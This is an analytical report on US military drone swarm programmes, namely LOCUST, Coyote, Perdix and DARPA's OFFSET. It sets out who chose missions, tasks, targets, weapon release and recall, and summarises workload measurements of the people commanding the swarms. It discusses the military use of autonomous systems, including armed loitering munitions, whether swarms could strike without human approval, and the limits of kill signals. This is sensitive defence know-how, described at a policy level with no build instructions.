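Descriptions of the LOCUST operator's role do not quite match. According to the Military.com article, the operator would pilot the whole swarm as a single unit. But by June 2016 Mastroianni was telling Hodge Seck that the drones were "flying themselves" and that the operator's role was "supervisory", with the ability to step in and change things. He also said that the drones would fly several different flight profiles, which suggests that people had planned much of the flight beforehand. If so, the LOCUST launches were closer to a fixed plan that an operator could interrupt. They could still count as swarms, because the drones exchanged information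 and kept their positions relative to each other.

The table sets out the six decisions for the August 2015 flight and for the launches at Yuma and in the Gulf of Mexico.

| Decision | Camp Roberts, 2015 | LOCUST, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The school's team planned the flight as an experiment | ONR planned the launches as demonstrations |
| Area and limits | The team set the two columns, the heights, the landing patterns and a software boundary before take-off | ONR chose the test areas and, for the ship launch, planned a landing on shore |
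| Task allocation | The mission plan gave each aircraft a column and a height, and each aircraft worked out which one to follow | Some drones left the group and returned, but ONR has not explained whether a person, a plan or the software selected them |
| Target | None | None that ONR has described, and any "engagement" was probably simulated |
| Weapon release | The aircraft had no weapons | ONR had not yet fitted payloads |
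| Recall | Operators could order one aircraft or a whole group to land, and a person could take over any aircraft by radio control | An operator could step in, but ONR has not described what a drone did if it lost contact |

The biggest gap is in the task allocation row. Before the ship launch, Winter said that four drones could leave a flock of 30, "go do something and come back". The manoeuvre would look the same on video whether the software picked the four in response to an order or engineers had named them before take-off. If the software picked them, LOCUST had achieved part of what Mastroianni wanted; otherwise, the manoeuvre was mainly a test of keeping formation.

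It is also unclear how many people LOCUST needed. In *LOCUST Launcher Fires A Swarm Of Navy Drones*, Atherton described a single human controlling the swarm from afar, and Mastroianni also spoke of one operator. Neither mentioned a second person monitoring the drones' health, as there was at Camp Roberts, or counted the people who loaded the tubes and collected the drones afterwards. One person may have given the orders, but neither account gives the size of the whole crew.

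ONR promised in 2015 that a human would always be monitoring the mission and could take control. That is a reasonable safeguard for an unarmed formation flight, but it would be weaker for an armed swarm. If 30 drones were diving at once, a single supervisor might be able to call off the whole attack but could hardly check where each drone was heading.

### From swarm to interceptor

Winter wanted the next phase, tentatively called LOCUST II, to show drones with different payloads working together. The 2017 budget document included a request for $3.5 million for 2018 to begin moving the swarm out of the laboratory. The Marine Corps would use the swarm first, launching drones from its Osprey aircraft and light vehicles to jam radios and counter roadside bombs. In a later phase, an uncrewed submarine would launch a swarm against enemy air defences.

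Very little of that money arrived. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows that LOCUST's demonstration line received only $13,000 in 2018, after Congress cut almost $57 million from the larger budget item that contained it. The line rose to nearly $2 million in 2019. LOCUST's research had separate funding, so the cut does not mean all work stopped. Warren, Jordan and Hauser were still studying how to scale the programme up in *An Analysis of How the U.S. Government Can Effectively Tackle Supply Chain Barriers* (September 2019).

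By then ONR was also backing a much larger experiment, part of a project called Super Swarm. ONR's magazine reported in 2020 that researchers had released 1,000 drones from a C-130 cargo plane and demonstrated behaviours that future swarms would need. The War Zone's *Navy Contract Exposes Plans to Launch Swarms of Drones From Unmanned Boats* quotes the passage, which doesn't describe those behaviours or how anyone commanded the drones. The release is therefore weaker evidence of collective autonomy than the 20-aircraft formation that Chung and colleagues measured.

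In February 2021 ONR gave Raytheon a contract worth up to almost $33 million for the Block 3, a new version of the Coyote that would be a loitering munition. A loitering munition is a drone that can circle while it looks for a target and then dives into it, destroying itself. ONR wanted to launch the drones from uncrewed boats and an uncrewed submarine, for reconnaissance as well as precision strikes.

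The contract announcement used the phrase "Autonomous Strike", which might suggest that the software would choose the targets, but it did not specify whether ONR wanted the swarm to attack automatically or with human approval. The War Zone notes that either is possible, and that loitering munitions typically show an operator live video until impact so that the operator can correct the aim or abort if a bystander appears. Human approval might be difficult from a submarine, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater and the submarine may need to stay hidden, though a drone already in the air could carry its own communications link.

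The Coyote has had its greatest success as an interceptor of other drones. In early 2017 the defence publisher Janes reported that the Army had asked for an interceptor version, and the Army announced a purchase in 2018. The Army's version carries a 1.8-kilogram fragmentation warhead, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Raytheon then replaced the propeller with a jet engine in the Block 2, which made the drone several times faster and far more expensive. In December 2023 the Army disclosed plans to buy 6,000 of the jet-powered interceptors between 2025 and 2029 at an estimated $100,000 each, more than six times what ONR paid for each Coyote in LOCUST.

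An interceptor does not need to be part of a swarm, because a radar finds the incoming drone and a Coyote goes after it without having to divide up work with other Coyotes. In July 2026 Raytheon said the Army had acknowledged 600 successful intercepts in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in that year's war with Iran.

The Block 3 has survived too, as a drone that can carry sensors, jammers or explosives. Raytheon now sells it as a "launched effect", the Army's term for a small drone released from an aircraft, vehicle or ground launcher. In March 2025 the company fired one from the missile launcher of a Bradley armoured vehicle. Photographs from June 2025 show Block 3 launchers on two Navy destroyers, and in April 2026 a third destroyer, the USS *Carl M. Levin*, appeared in the Pacific with a larger launcher that holds eight. So the Navy eventually put tube-launched Coyotes on its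 warships, but it has not said publicly whether these can fly as a swarm.

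## The 103-drone Perdix release of October 2016

In late October 2016, three Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones, called Perdix, over the China Lake test range in California. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which looks for new uses for existing technology, ran the test with the Navy's aviation command. The swarm was about three times the size of the one the LOCUST program launched from a ship around the same time. The drones carried no weapons and had to survive being ejected from a jet. People gave the swarm its missions, and software on the drones determined how to carry them out.

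### From student project to flare dispenser

Students in MIT's aeronautics department built the first Perdix in 2010, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, though other accounts say 2011. The National Interest's *Pentagon Mad Scientists Have Made the F-16 Even More Lethal* reported that they wanted it for environmental monitoring and tested it from balloons. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013, after the folding-wing design proved able to withstand a launch force of 300 times gravity.

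The drone that flew at China Lake was the sixth generation of Perdix. Its body was 16.5 centimetres long and its wings spanned 30 centimetres. It weighed 290 grams and could fly for a little over 20 minutes at 40 to 60 knots, according to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. The engineers used only commercial parts, many of them developed for smartphones, so they could upgrade the drone every few months.

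Fighters carry dispensers that eject flares to decoy heat-seeking missiles, and the dispensers are among the few places on a jet that can hold something disposable. Motherboard noted that all of the roughly 3,000 US fighters have them, so any of them could in theory launch Perdix. But the dispensers are small and unheated. A carbon-fibre canister protects each drone from the wind as it leaves the jet, and a parachute slows its fall. The drone then sheds both, unfolds its wings and starts its motor. As it falls, its computer boots up, works out which way the drone is pointing and corrects for small differences in weight between drones. It then searches for the other drones by radio.

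The Air Force Test Pilot School made the first drops from F-16s in September 2014, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to the fact sheet, Perdix flew 90 missions in September 2015 during Northern Edge, an exercise in Alaska, including one with a swarm of 20 drones. Motherboard dated the exercise to June and counted 72 launches, perhaps because it left out drones launched from the ground.

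Many of the early drones failed. The cold destroyed some, and others never made radio contact. SCO's director, William Roper, told reporters that the team had flown Perdix more than 500 times by September 2016, including about 300 launches from aircraft, according to Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet's Flare Dispensers* (2016).

### The count at China Lake

The Department of Defense (2017) announced the test on 9 January 2017, the day after CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast film of it, and dated it only to October 2016. NAVAIR's *'60 Minutes' showcases work at China Lake*, the Navy's own account, dates the test to 25 October, while USNI News' *Navy Super Hornet Micro-drone Experiment* and several other accounts say 26 October. Defense Media Network's *DOD Successfully Demonstrates Aerial Autonomous Drone Swarm* gives 16 October but cites the Pentagon's release, so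 that date is probably a misreading of "October 2016".

The official count is 103, but in 60 Minutes' *Military Drones* a member of the test team tells the reporter there are "104 in the swarm" and then "104 alive". Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* reported that Roper said eight months later that more than 90 per cent of the drones had survived their release. If the jets released 103, at least 93 survived. If 104 was the number that survived and joined the network, the jets must have released more, perhaps as many as 115. The Pentagon's wording, "103 Perdix drones launched", favours the first reading. Nobody has published the number still flying at the end, and International Business Times' *Military Drones* reported that several crashed during the test.

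Alex Ordway, the Navy's test engineer for Perdix, said the swarm was more than three times larger than any known swarm launched from the air or the ground. That is true compared with LOCUST's 33 drones, but the Naval Postgraduate School had flown 50 aircraft at once the year before, so the China Lake swarm was roughly twice as large as the earlier record.

### Three announced behaviours

The Pentagon said the drones had shown "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing", but it did not define these terms or publish any measurements. Most of the other evidence comes from a short official video, the CBS report and Roper's interviews. The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* complained that such reports, which depend on the Pentagon for access, can be closer to advertising than to journalism. The criticism is partly fair, since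 CBS asked few questions about how the swarm worked. But Roper let a television crew film a test that might have failed.

Collective decision-making here mostly means that the drones divide up tasks among themselves. CBS showed this most clearly with a group of only eight drones. The team ordered them to fly down a road together, and a computer screen showed them dividing up the work. Each drone radioed its position and current task to the others, many times a second while they were "first sorting out" the job. Roper wanted them to reach a "good enough solution" and get on with it rather than look for the best possible plan, which makes sense for a drone with 20 minutes of battery.

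There is less evidence about the full swarm. In the official video, the drones visit three targets in turn and then form a circle. International Business Times wrote that the drones decided together when each mission was complete before starting the next. That may be true, but an operator or a timer could also have started each new mission.

In adaptive formation flying, the drones keep a safe distance from each other while the group changes shape or size. CBS filmed the drones gathering into a tighter swarm as they came down towards the cameras, which is reasonable evidence that they could fly close together. The circle is weaker evidence, because a hundred drones could all circle a marked point without reacting to each other if each kept to its own height, as at Camp Roberts. SCO has not said how the Perdix drones stayed apart, how close they came or whether any collided.

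A swarm is self-healing if the remaining drones detect that one has gone and adjust to cover for it. Roper told Air Force Magazine that the team tested this by removing drones to see whether the others would detect the loss and relay it, then putting drones back to see whether the swarm would assign them a task again. Removing drones deliberately is a better test than waiting for accidents because the engineers know exactly when each drone left. Roper said he was "very pleased" with the software, but gave no figures for how quickly the swarm reacted or how often it failed to.

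Gallagher (2017), in *DOD successfully tests terrifying swarm of 104 micro-drones*, instead used the phrase "self-healing communications", which suggests that the radio network finds new routes for messages when a drone drops out. The swarm might well need this too, since the remaining drones can't cover for a lost one unless they receive data about the loss.

In January 2017, the Pentagon announced that all three behaviours had been successful, while CBS reported that there were still "reams of data" to analyse. Roper's team was still analysing it that summer.

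### A "distributed brain"

Roper described Perdix as "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain for decision-making". Each drone has its own processor and shares information with the others, and the group's plan emerges from those exchanges rather than from a single computer running the swarm. SCO has not published the algorithm. Because the swarm has no leader, the enemy cannot stop it by shooting down one particular drone. The aircraft at Camp Roberts did follow a leader, but they could choose a new one if it dropped out.

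Such a design depends heavily on radio. Roper said that every Perdix communicates with every other. For a swarm of *n* drones, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2,

which comes to 5,253 for 103 drones. The drones do not need a separate conversation for each pair, because one broadcast can reach all of them. But if they share a channel, they have to take turns. At ten messages a second from each drone, the rate that the aircraft at Camp Roberts used for their positions, 103 drones would send 1,030 messages a second. Each message would have to fit into less than a thousandth of a second. The actual rate for Perdix is not public, and the drones may transmit less often once they have agreed on a plan.

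Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed Duke University's robotics programme at the time, told Smithsonian magazine that a swarm's size has no theoretical limit but that bandwidth limits it in practice.

Distance also makes coordination harder. CBS reported that the swarm patrolled an area of three square miles (almost eight square kilometres), so drones at opposite ends could be about three kilometres apart. If they are out of radio range of each other, other drones must relay their messages, which adds traffic and delay. During that delay, two drones may take the same job, or each may leave it to the other. A leaderless swarm can tolerate some of these errors if the drones keep correcting their plans. The Naval Postgraduate School measured how many messages got through between its aircraft, but SCO has published nothing similar for Perdix.

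Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* suggested that the swarm could keep flying to a preset list of objectives if jamming cut off its human controller. That is plausible, but jamming could also cut the links between the drones, leaving a hundred separate aircraft with the same instructions.

Roper also said that the drones are not "pre-programmed synchronized individuals". This is true of their flight paths, if his description of the software is accurate, but people did program the behaviours. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office, the drones cannot change their plays, which lets operators predict what the swarm will do.

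### What the operators ordered

The fact sheet compares the operator to a sports coach who calls a play, such as surveying a field, and leaves the team to run it. "All the user has to talk to is the swarm," Roper told Defense One. At China Lake, the drones were ordered to patrol the three-square-mile area and visit a series of points that a human controller had set. People chose the destinations but did not steer each drone along the way, so the CBS News producer went too far in saying, in *Capturing the swarm*, that "even the technicians can't control where they're going".

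It is less clear when the drones received these orders. The comparison with a coach suggests that an operator gave them during the flight. But Roper had also said that a Perdix "knows its mission" once it has started up and linked to the others, which suggests that the team loaded at least the first order before take-off. SCO has not said how many operators there were.

The engineers wrote one of the plays, the final manoeuvre (presumably the circle), at China Lake. They decided after arriving that they needed it and programmed it within hours. Roper presented this as a strength, and for an unarmed drone it is. But writing a new behaviour that quickly for an armed swarm would leave little time to test it.

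| Decision | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | SCO and the Navy planned the test, and operators gave the swarm its missions | Before the flight, and possibly during it |
| Area and limits | People chose the test range and the patrol area | Before the flight |
| Task allocation | The drones' software divided the work, according to SCO | During the flight |
| Target | People chose the points to visit, and no account describes the drones finding anything to follow or inspect | Before the flight, and possibly during it |
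| Weapon release | Nobody, because the drones had no weapons | Never |
| Recall | The team had a "kill signal" that could shut down a drone | During the flight, after 60 seconds without a response |

The kill signal could work only if the drone could still receive it. A Perdix with a failed receiver would keep flying until it crashed or its battery ran out. That is a small risk with a 290-gram drone over an empty test range, but the same fault would be far more dangerous in a drone carrying explosives.

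No account of the test mentions a weapon, and Roper said months later that his team could now "start thinking about payloads". Defence Industries' *Strategic Capabilities Office Focused On Autonomy For USAF, Marines* (2016) describes a built-in camera, but nobody has shown that the swarm used cameras to search for anything at China Lake. Outside analysts proposed more aggressive uses, such as flying the drones into the engines of enemy aircraft. CBS suggested that an operator could tell a swarm with cameras what to look for and send it to search every road for fleeing terrorists.

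The Pentagon's announcement says Roper stressed that the future would be one "where humans will always be in the loop". Because the test was unarmed, it could not show whether humans would stay in the loop in combat.

### What became of Perdix

Roper had planned to decide by the end of September 2017 whether Perdix was ready to pass to the Air Force. CBS reported that it could enter service as early as that year, and SCO was looking for companies that could build batches of up to 1,000. In mid-2017 Roper told Air Force Magazine that the Marine Corps, Navy and special operations forces were also interested. He expected to finish designing a seventh generation, possibly with software that could learn, by the end of the summer.

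The design took longer than that. In February 2018, *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2018), a budget document from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, still listed completing the basic design among the plans for that fiscal year, with the first flights of the new version to follow in 2019. Perdix received $1.6 million in 2017, and SCO planned to spend $7 million on it in 2018 and almost $11 million in 2019. These were small sums for the office, whose budget line for such projects came to more than $1.4 billion in 2019. It planned to spend more than twice the Perdix amount that year on Hornet's Nest, another drone it wanted to fit to aircraft, though most details of that project were classified.

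The public record of Perdix appears to end there. No service is known to have bought it, and nothing public indicates that the seventh generation ever flew. Dan Ward, a former Air Force officer, had warned in Motherboard that senior leaders might ruin the project by "helping" it with more money, people and bureaucracy. The budget figures show little sign of this, at least up to 2018, because Perdix was still a small project. SCO may have cancelled it, absorbed it into another programme or continued it in secret.

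## How DARPA's OFFSET teams let one person direct a hundred robots, 2017–2021

In 2017 DARPA began the OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots for use in cities. Its manager, Timothy Chung, had earlier led the fifty-aircraft flight at Camp Roberts. OFFSET's robots had to work among walls and power lines, and the person directing them had to keep assigning them new tasks for hours at a time. At the final exercise, in November 2021, one user commanded 174 real vehicles, with about a dozen colleagues in support.

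DARPA paid two teams to build complete swarm systems. Raytheon BBN led the team behind CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), and Northrop Grumman built RISE. Smaller firms and universities, known as "sprinters", contributed extra tactics, sensors and hardware. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports six field exercises. The first was indoors at a New York fire department training site in March 2018. The next four were at military bases in California, Georgia, Mississippi and Washington state, and the last was at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. It is called FX-6 because the numbering started at zero and DARPA cancelled FX-5 during the pandemic.

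The vehicles were small commercial models. CCAST's cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and the team had 139 drones and 44 ground robots at Fort Campbell, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). The exercise took place in a mock town about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy force was developing a weaponised disease somewhere in the town. The swarm had to enter from the south, gather intelligence, isolate the main targets, raid the buildings and then seize key ground.

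### One order, four layers

Every OFFSET order passed through four layers: the mission, the tactic (OFFSET's word for a play), the primitive and the algorithm. In a mission to find out where the enemy is hiding, for example, the person in charge might want to survey one building.

In CCAST, one person, the swarm commander, gave the swarm all its orders. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* that the commander had a building surveyed by clicking on it and then clicking again to send the "surveil" tactic. The survey needed five drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. A central program called the dispatcher received the order and assigned the nearest drones that had the right cameras and no other job. The commander could choose particular drones instead, but this took longer.

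Each drone then carried out its part as a series of primitives, such as moving to a point. It took off, climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, and flew to the building. It descended, often to about five metres above the ground, to inspect its side of the building. It then flew back to its launch point.

Lower-level algorithms handled jobs such as route planning. CCAST's route planner built a branching tree of possible paths from randomly chosen points, so drones heading the same way tended to find different paths. A drone blocked by other vehicles had to hover while it looked for a new route, which drained its battery. Brown and Adams studied these jams because DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small. The vehicles' satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the crew had to park them five metres apart.

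The commander chose the building and the tactic, a central program assigned the drones, and each drone planned its own route. The system picked the best or closest vehicle without further human input, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. This was collective autonomy in task allocation, although a single program made the assignments.

RISE used the same layers but allocated tasks by auction. Its software split a tactic into tasks and announced them by radio. Each robot replied with a bid based on factors such as its distance from the task, its battery and its health, and the central software compared the bids and assigned the tasks. Taranta and colleagues preferred this to having the robots allocate tasks among themselves because it gave the operator more control and needed less radio traffic. They acknowledge that if the central software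 failed, nobody could command the swarm at all. Heron Systems, a sprinter, demonstrated a decentralised auction with RISE at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which robots that had lost contact with the operator's software could still take on tasks through other robots.

Another experiment did without a dispatcher altogether. At Camp Shelby, Mississippi, in December 2019, Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, had a user shade areas of a map on a tablet, and four rovers each planned their own search. The aim was for the group to spend time in each place in proportion to its importance. Each rover tried to reduce a measure of the mismatch, which, apart from a constant, is

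E = Σ Λₖ(cₖ − φₖ)².

The software describes two maps as sums of wave patterns, from broad to fine. One map shows where the user wants the rovers to spend their time, and φₖ is the strength of pattern *k* in it. The other shows where they have spent it, and cₖ is the strength of the same pattern there. The weight Λₖ makes broad patterns count for more than fine ones. The rovers had to exchange only their values of cₖ, and one that lost contact would try to cover the whole area alone. Prabhakar and colleagues calculate that each robot's computing load does not grow with the size of the swarm, but they tested the software on only four real rovers.

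### Plans written beforehand

The CCAST team wrote a mission plan before each session, so the commander did not have to order every survey separately. The team could also rehearse the plan in a simulator. Once the crew switched on the vehicles in the launch area, the software matched them to the roles in the plan. A tactic could start at the beginning of the mission, when an earlier tactic finished, or when somebody sent a signal. Signals appeared on the commander's display as red buttons with raised covers.

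In the first phase, groups of drones usually surveyed different parts of the town. Each part had its own signal, so the commander could stagger the groups and reduce the risk of collisions. The second phase used their findings to locate the main target, and the third dealt with it. The commander decided when conditions were right to release each phase, although software could also send signals.

RISE's operator could link tactics in a similar way. In one run at Fort Campbell, three fixed-wing drones set off first to scan the town from above. A minute later quadcopters began three lower scans, and after another minute two groups of ground robots drove north along routes the operator had drawn. Sending out every available vehicle took nine tactics. The operator also had to draw no-go zones around trees that were missing from the software's map.

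These plans combined two command concepts. People fixed the opening moves in advance, then chose further plays during the mission. CCAST's plans ran out quickly, and the commander then had to respond to whatever the swarm had found. Walker and colleagues report that an average session at Fort Campbell involved 147 tactics, compared with 33 at the 2020 exercise in Washington state. They attribute the system's improvement largely to better menus and controls for the mission plan.

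### A headset and a sketch

CCAST's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and stood over a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could turn the model, enlarge it or look inside a building, and could point at a drone to see its battery level and current task. At Fort Campbell the commander worked from a cold upstairs room and could hear the drones take off but not see them. Cold had caused trouble with the hand controllers at an earlier exercise, so the team kept them inside the commander's clothes or used hand warmers.

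At Fort Campbell, RISE's operator instead drew on a map, using a mouse and a laptop. Drawing a circle requested an overhead scan, for example, and scribbling over a tactic cancelled it. The software filled in some details from the symbol's position. If the operator drew the symbol for a building scan, the software selected the nearest building. RISE also ran on tablets and headsets, with the same gestures.

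The two teams' radio networks differed as well. CCAST used LTE, the technology behind 4G mobile phones. Its vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so they could lose contact behind a building. RISE had also begun with central access points, but found large dead zones among the concrete walls and then switched to a mesh network. The robots' standard messaging software could not handle more than a few tens of robots on the mesh, so the team had to write its own.

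### Counting the robots

By the end of the Fort Campbell exercise, RISE had one user controlling 174 real vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Janes had reported before the event that both teams would try for more than 200 under a single operator. RISE fell short, and CCAST exceeded 200 only by including simulated vehicles.

CCAST often ran a live-virtual swarm, in which real and simulated vehicles take orders through the same interface. C4ISRNET reports that CCAST's swarm had 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Walker and colleagues write that one commander controlled up to 226 "assets", but the team had only 183 real vehicles, so at least 43 must have been simulated. Simulated vehicles are a fair test of the interface, because the commander has to give them work too, but a poor test of the radios and of hardware that can break. DARPA's figure of more than 300 platforms covers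 both teams' swarms operating at the same time, each in its own half of the town.

The 174 vehicles also did less than the full scenario called for. RISE's ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the opening reconnaissance. The swarm was good at reconnaissance, and in one run it took roughly 20 minutes to find about 600 of the objects that the organisers had placed around the town. C4ISRNET reported this result alongside the figure of 174 vehicles, but Taranta and colleagues attribute it to a run with 100.

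Group orders made such numbers possible, as a fan-out calculation shows. Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention and can then work alone for nine minutes, or 540 seconds. The fan-out is the sum of the two times divided by the operator's time, (540 + 30) / 30 = 19, so one person can keep 19 drones busy. That is more than the eight to twelve robots that operators managed in earlier research. If the operator instead uses each 30 seconds to send a team of five drones to survey a building, they can keep 19 teams, or 95 drones, busy. With teams of ten, the total would be 190. These figures are illustrative, but nine minutes is realistic for CCAST's drones, which flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery.

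Walker and colleagues argue that fan-out no longer applies when an operator treats the whole swarm as one entity. Such a swarm may even do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, because a new order can interrupt it before it has settled into the last one. But they found that CCAST's commanders often went back to directing single robots late in a mission, sometimes from one waypoint to the next. Some tasks required this, such as dealing with a hazard in a doorway, and radio link and software failures led to more of it. In the example above, the operator would then be back to a fan-out of 19.

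When a robot broke down in OFFSET, the mission could often continue, but the robot still took up the commander's attention. This also weakens the common argument that swarms can easily absorb the loss of a few members.

### The people around the "one person"

RISE divided control between two people. The "swarm commander" planned the mission and decided what to do next but, despite the title, gave the swarm no orders. A "swarm operator" turned the commander's decisions into tactics. In *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021), Chung spoke of "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander", which was more precise than many of the headlines.

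A third person, the health engineer, watched the network and dealt with faulty robots. A field operations officer ran the work on the ground, with eight or nine people to set out, recover and repair the vehicles and keep the area safe. An engineer from the radio manufacturer also helped. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about one for every 13.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes CCAST's similar crew. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, and other team members swapped the drones' batteries by hand. Sessions lasted up to three and a half hours, so a drone that flew almost constantly would have needed roughly 10 to 20 batteries. Drones "killed" in the scenario flew back to the launch area, where somebody walked among them with a Bluetooth device to revive them.

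Sentien Robotics, another sprinter, brought a trailer that automated some of this labour by storing, charging, launching and recovering drones. DARPA says the design could handle up to 80 drones, but it had only two landing pads, so it suited a steady stream of flights better than a mass launch.

John Watson, who ran training at Fort Campbell, told Steinquest that scouting the mock town would normally take more than a company of soldiers, and that one soldier could do it with a fully developed swarm. The exercise supports the idea that a swarm would allow far fewer scouts to do the job, but one soldier is too few unless somebody else looks after the robots.

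CCAST's two commanders were also experts who had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Adams and colleagues, who also measured the commanders' workload, answer the question in their title with "Yes!". That is fair for trained developers, but it doesn't establish how an ordinary soldier would do. To test this, soldiers were due to command the swarm in a trial at Fort Benning in early 2022.

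### Printed enemies and civilians

Paper tags represented most of the enemies in the mock town. The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, which ran the exercises for DARPA, put up 1,901 AprilTags at Fort Campbell, printed black-and-white patterns similar to QR codes that a camera can read easily. The robot's software looked up each tag's number to learn whether it stood for a hostile fighter, a civilian, a medic, a bomb or something else. Some tags had a smaller one nested inside. From a distance, a robot could tell only that the tag represented a person, and it had to come closer to learn whether the person was hostile.

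The exercises also simulated fighting. Some tags had a small computer and a Bluetooth radio. A "bomb" could disable a robot that came too close, and a robot with the right pretend payload could disable the bomb or "secure" a fighter. Some targets required several robots at once.

The tags were a sensible choice because they let the teams test how a swarm shares and responds to information without first having to solve the problem of recognising people. But this means OFFSET provides no evidence that a swarm can tell a fighter from a civilian. A robot could miss a tag, but it did not have to decide whether a person was armed, because the organisers had made that judgement when they assigned the numbers.

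It is also unclear how often a person ordered these mock attacks. Walker and colleagues describe a commander who saw a hostile tag appear on the display and told the swarm to engage it, sometimes leaving the dispatcher to choose the robot. But Adams and colleagues write that recognising a tag "triggers any necessary vehicle responses", which could include an attack. RISE's design also allowed for a primitive that would interrupt a robot's journey to engage a threat it could not escape. With real weapons, a robot that attacked whatever its lookup table listed as hostile, without an operator selecting the target, would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

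### Who decided what

| Decision | CCAST | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The organisers wrote the scenario, the team wrote the plan, and the swarm commander released its phases | The organisers wrote the scenario, and the swarm commander planned the mission and started it |
| Area and limits | The organisers set the range and launch area, and the team marked buildings and obstacles on the map | The organisers set the range, and the swarm operator drew search areas, routes and no-go zones |
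| Task allocation | The dispatcher chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, unless the commander named them | Central software compared the robots' bids, and the operator could limit the choice to certain robots |
| Target | The commander or the plan chose which buildings to survey, and the organisers had decided which tags were hostile | The commander and operator chose where to search, and the organisers had decided which tags were hostile |
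| Weapon release | Nobody fired a real weapon, and the commander could order a mock attack, but some may have been automatic | Nobody fired a real weapon, and the operator could order a mock attack, but the design also allowed automatic ones |
| Recall | The commander could end a tactic or call a drone back, if the drone was in radio contact | The operator could cancel a tactic, or make every drone land at once over a separate emergency channel |

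## What the OFFSET workload measurements found

One person may have time to direct a hundred robots but still be overloaded. At OFFSET's last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams and colleagues fitted sensors to CCAST's two swarm commanders to measure their workload. They estimated that the commanders were overloaded about 3 per cent of the time, and never for much more than four minutes in a row. Workload was often highest when something had failed and a commander had to deal with it manually. These results are the main evidence for the paper's answer of "Yes!" to whether one person can direct a hundred robots, but they come from two people who had helped to build the system, and much of the sensor data was missing.

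### How the researchers measured workload

Workload here means how much of a person's mental, sensory and physical capacity a job uses. The researchers collected data in twelve of CCAST's twenty shifts at the exercise. The commanders, called SC1 and SC2 in the paper, usually took turns. Both spent several hours a week using CCAST's virtual-reality interface.

Each commander wore a headset microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A sound meter stood on the table. Adams and a colleague, Jamison Heard, had developed an algorithm that divides workload into five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. The algorithm takes thirty seconds of readings at a time, calculates features such as the average and the trend, and passes them to a separate neural network for each component it can measure. It then combines the components into a single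 score.

The algorithm produced a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. Scores of 25 or below counted as underload, when a person has so little to do that performance may slip, and scores of 60 or above counted as overload.

About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each of the five workload components from 1 to 7, along with stress and fatigue. The experimenter soon shortened the question to the commander's name and one word, such as "cognitive", to keep the interruption brief. The researchers converted the answers to a scale of 1 to 100. After the exercise, each commander weighted the components by how much each had added to the overall load. SC1 gave the most weight to visual workload and SC2 to cognitive workload.

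### Results by shift

The vehicle counts in the table come mainly from briefings before each shift, so some of these vehicles never took part.

| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Average score | Scores in overload | Average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | SC1 | 0 | 80 | 45 | 0.9% | 28 |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | SC1 | 0 | 26 | 52 | 9.5% | 22 |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | SC2 | 0 | 26 | 48 | 0% | 28 |
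| 11 Nov, 18:00 | SC1 | 0 | Up to 93 | 44 | 0% | 32 |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | SC2 | 55 | 25 | 49 | 3.3% | 37 |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | SC1 | 74 | 20 | 44 | 2.2% | 35 |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | SC1 | 86 or 93 | Up to 118 | 43 | 0.5% | 37 |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | SC2 | 91 | 30 | 50 | 7.7% | 44 |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | SC2 | 81 (118 planned) | Up to 125 | 50 | 6.1% | 33 |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | SC1 | 31 | 0 | 42 | 0% | 27 |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | SC2 | 27 | 0 | 48 | 2.3% | 29 |
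| 18 Nov, 13:30 | Both (data for SC1 only) | 140 | 50 | 42 | 0% | 38 |

Rain kept the team in a hotel conference room on 11 November, so the four shifts that day used only simulated vehicles. The paper gives two different figures for the number of real vehicles on 14 November, 86 and 93.

Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in overload. The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because it divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total. At five seconds per score, the commanders spent about 31 minutes out of almost 17 hours in overload. SC2 was in overload for 4.8 per cent of the time and SC1 for 1.7 per cent.

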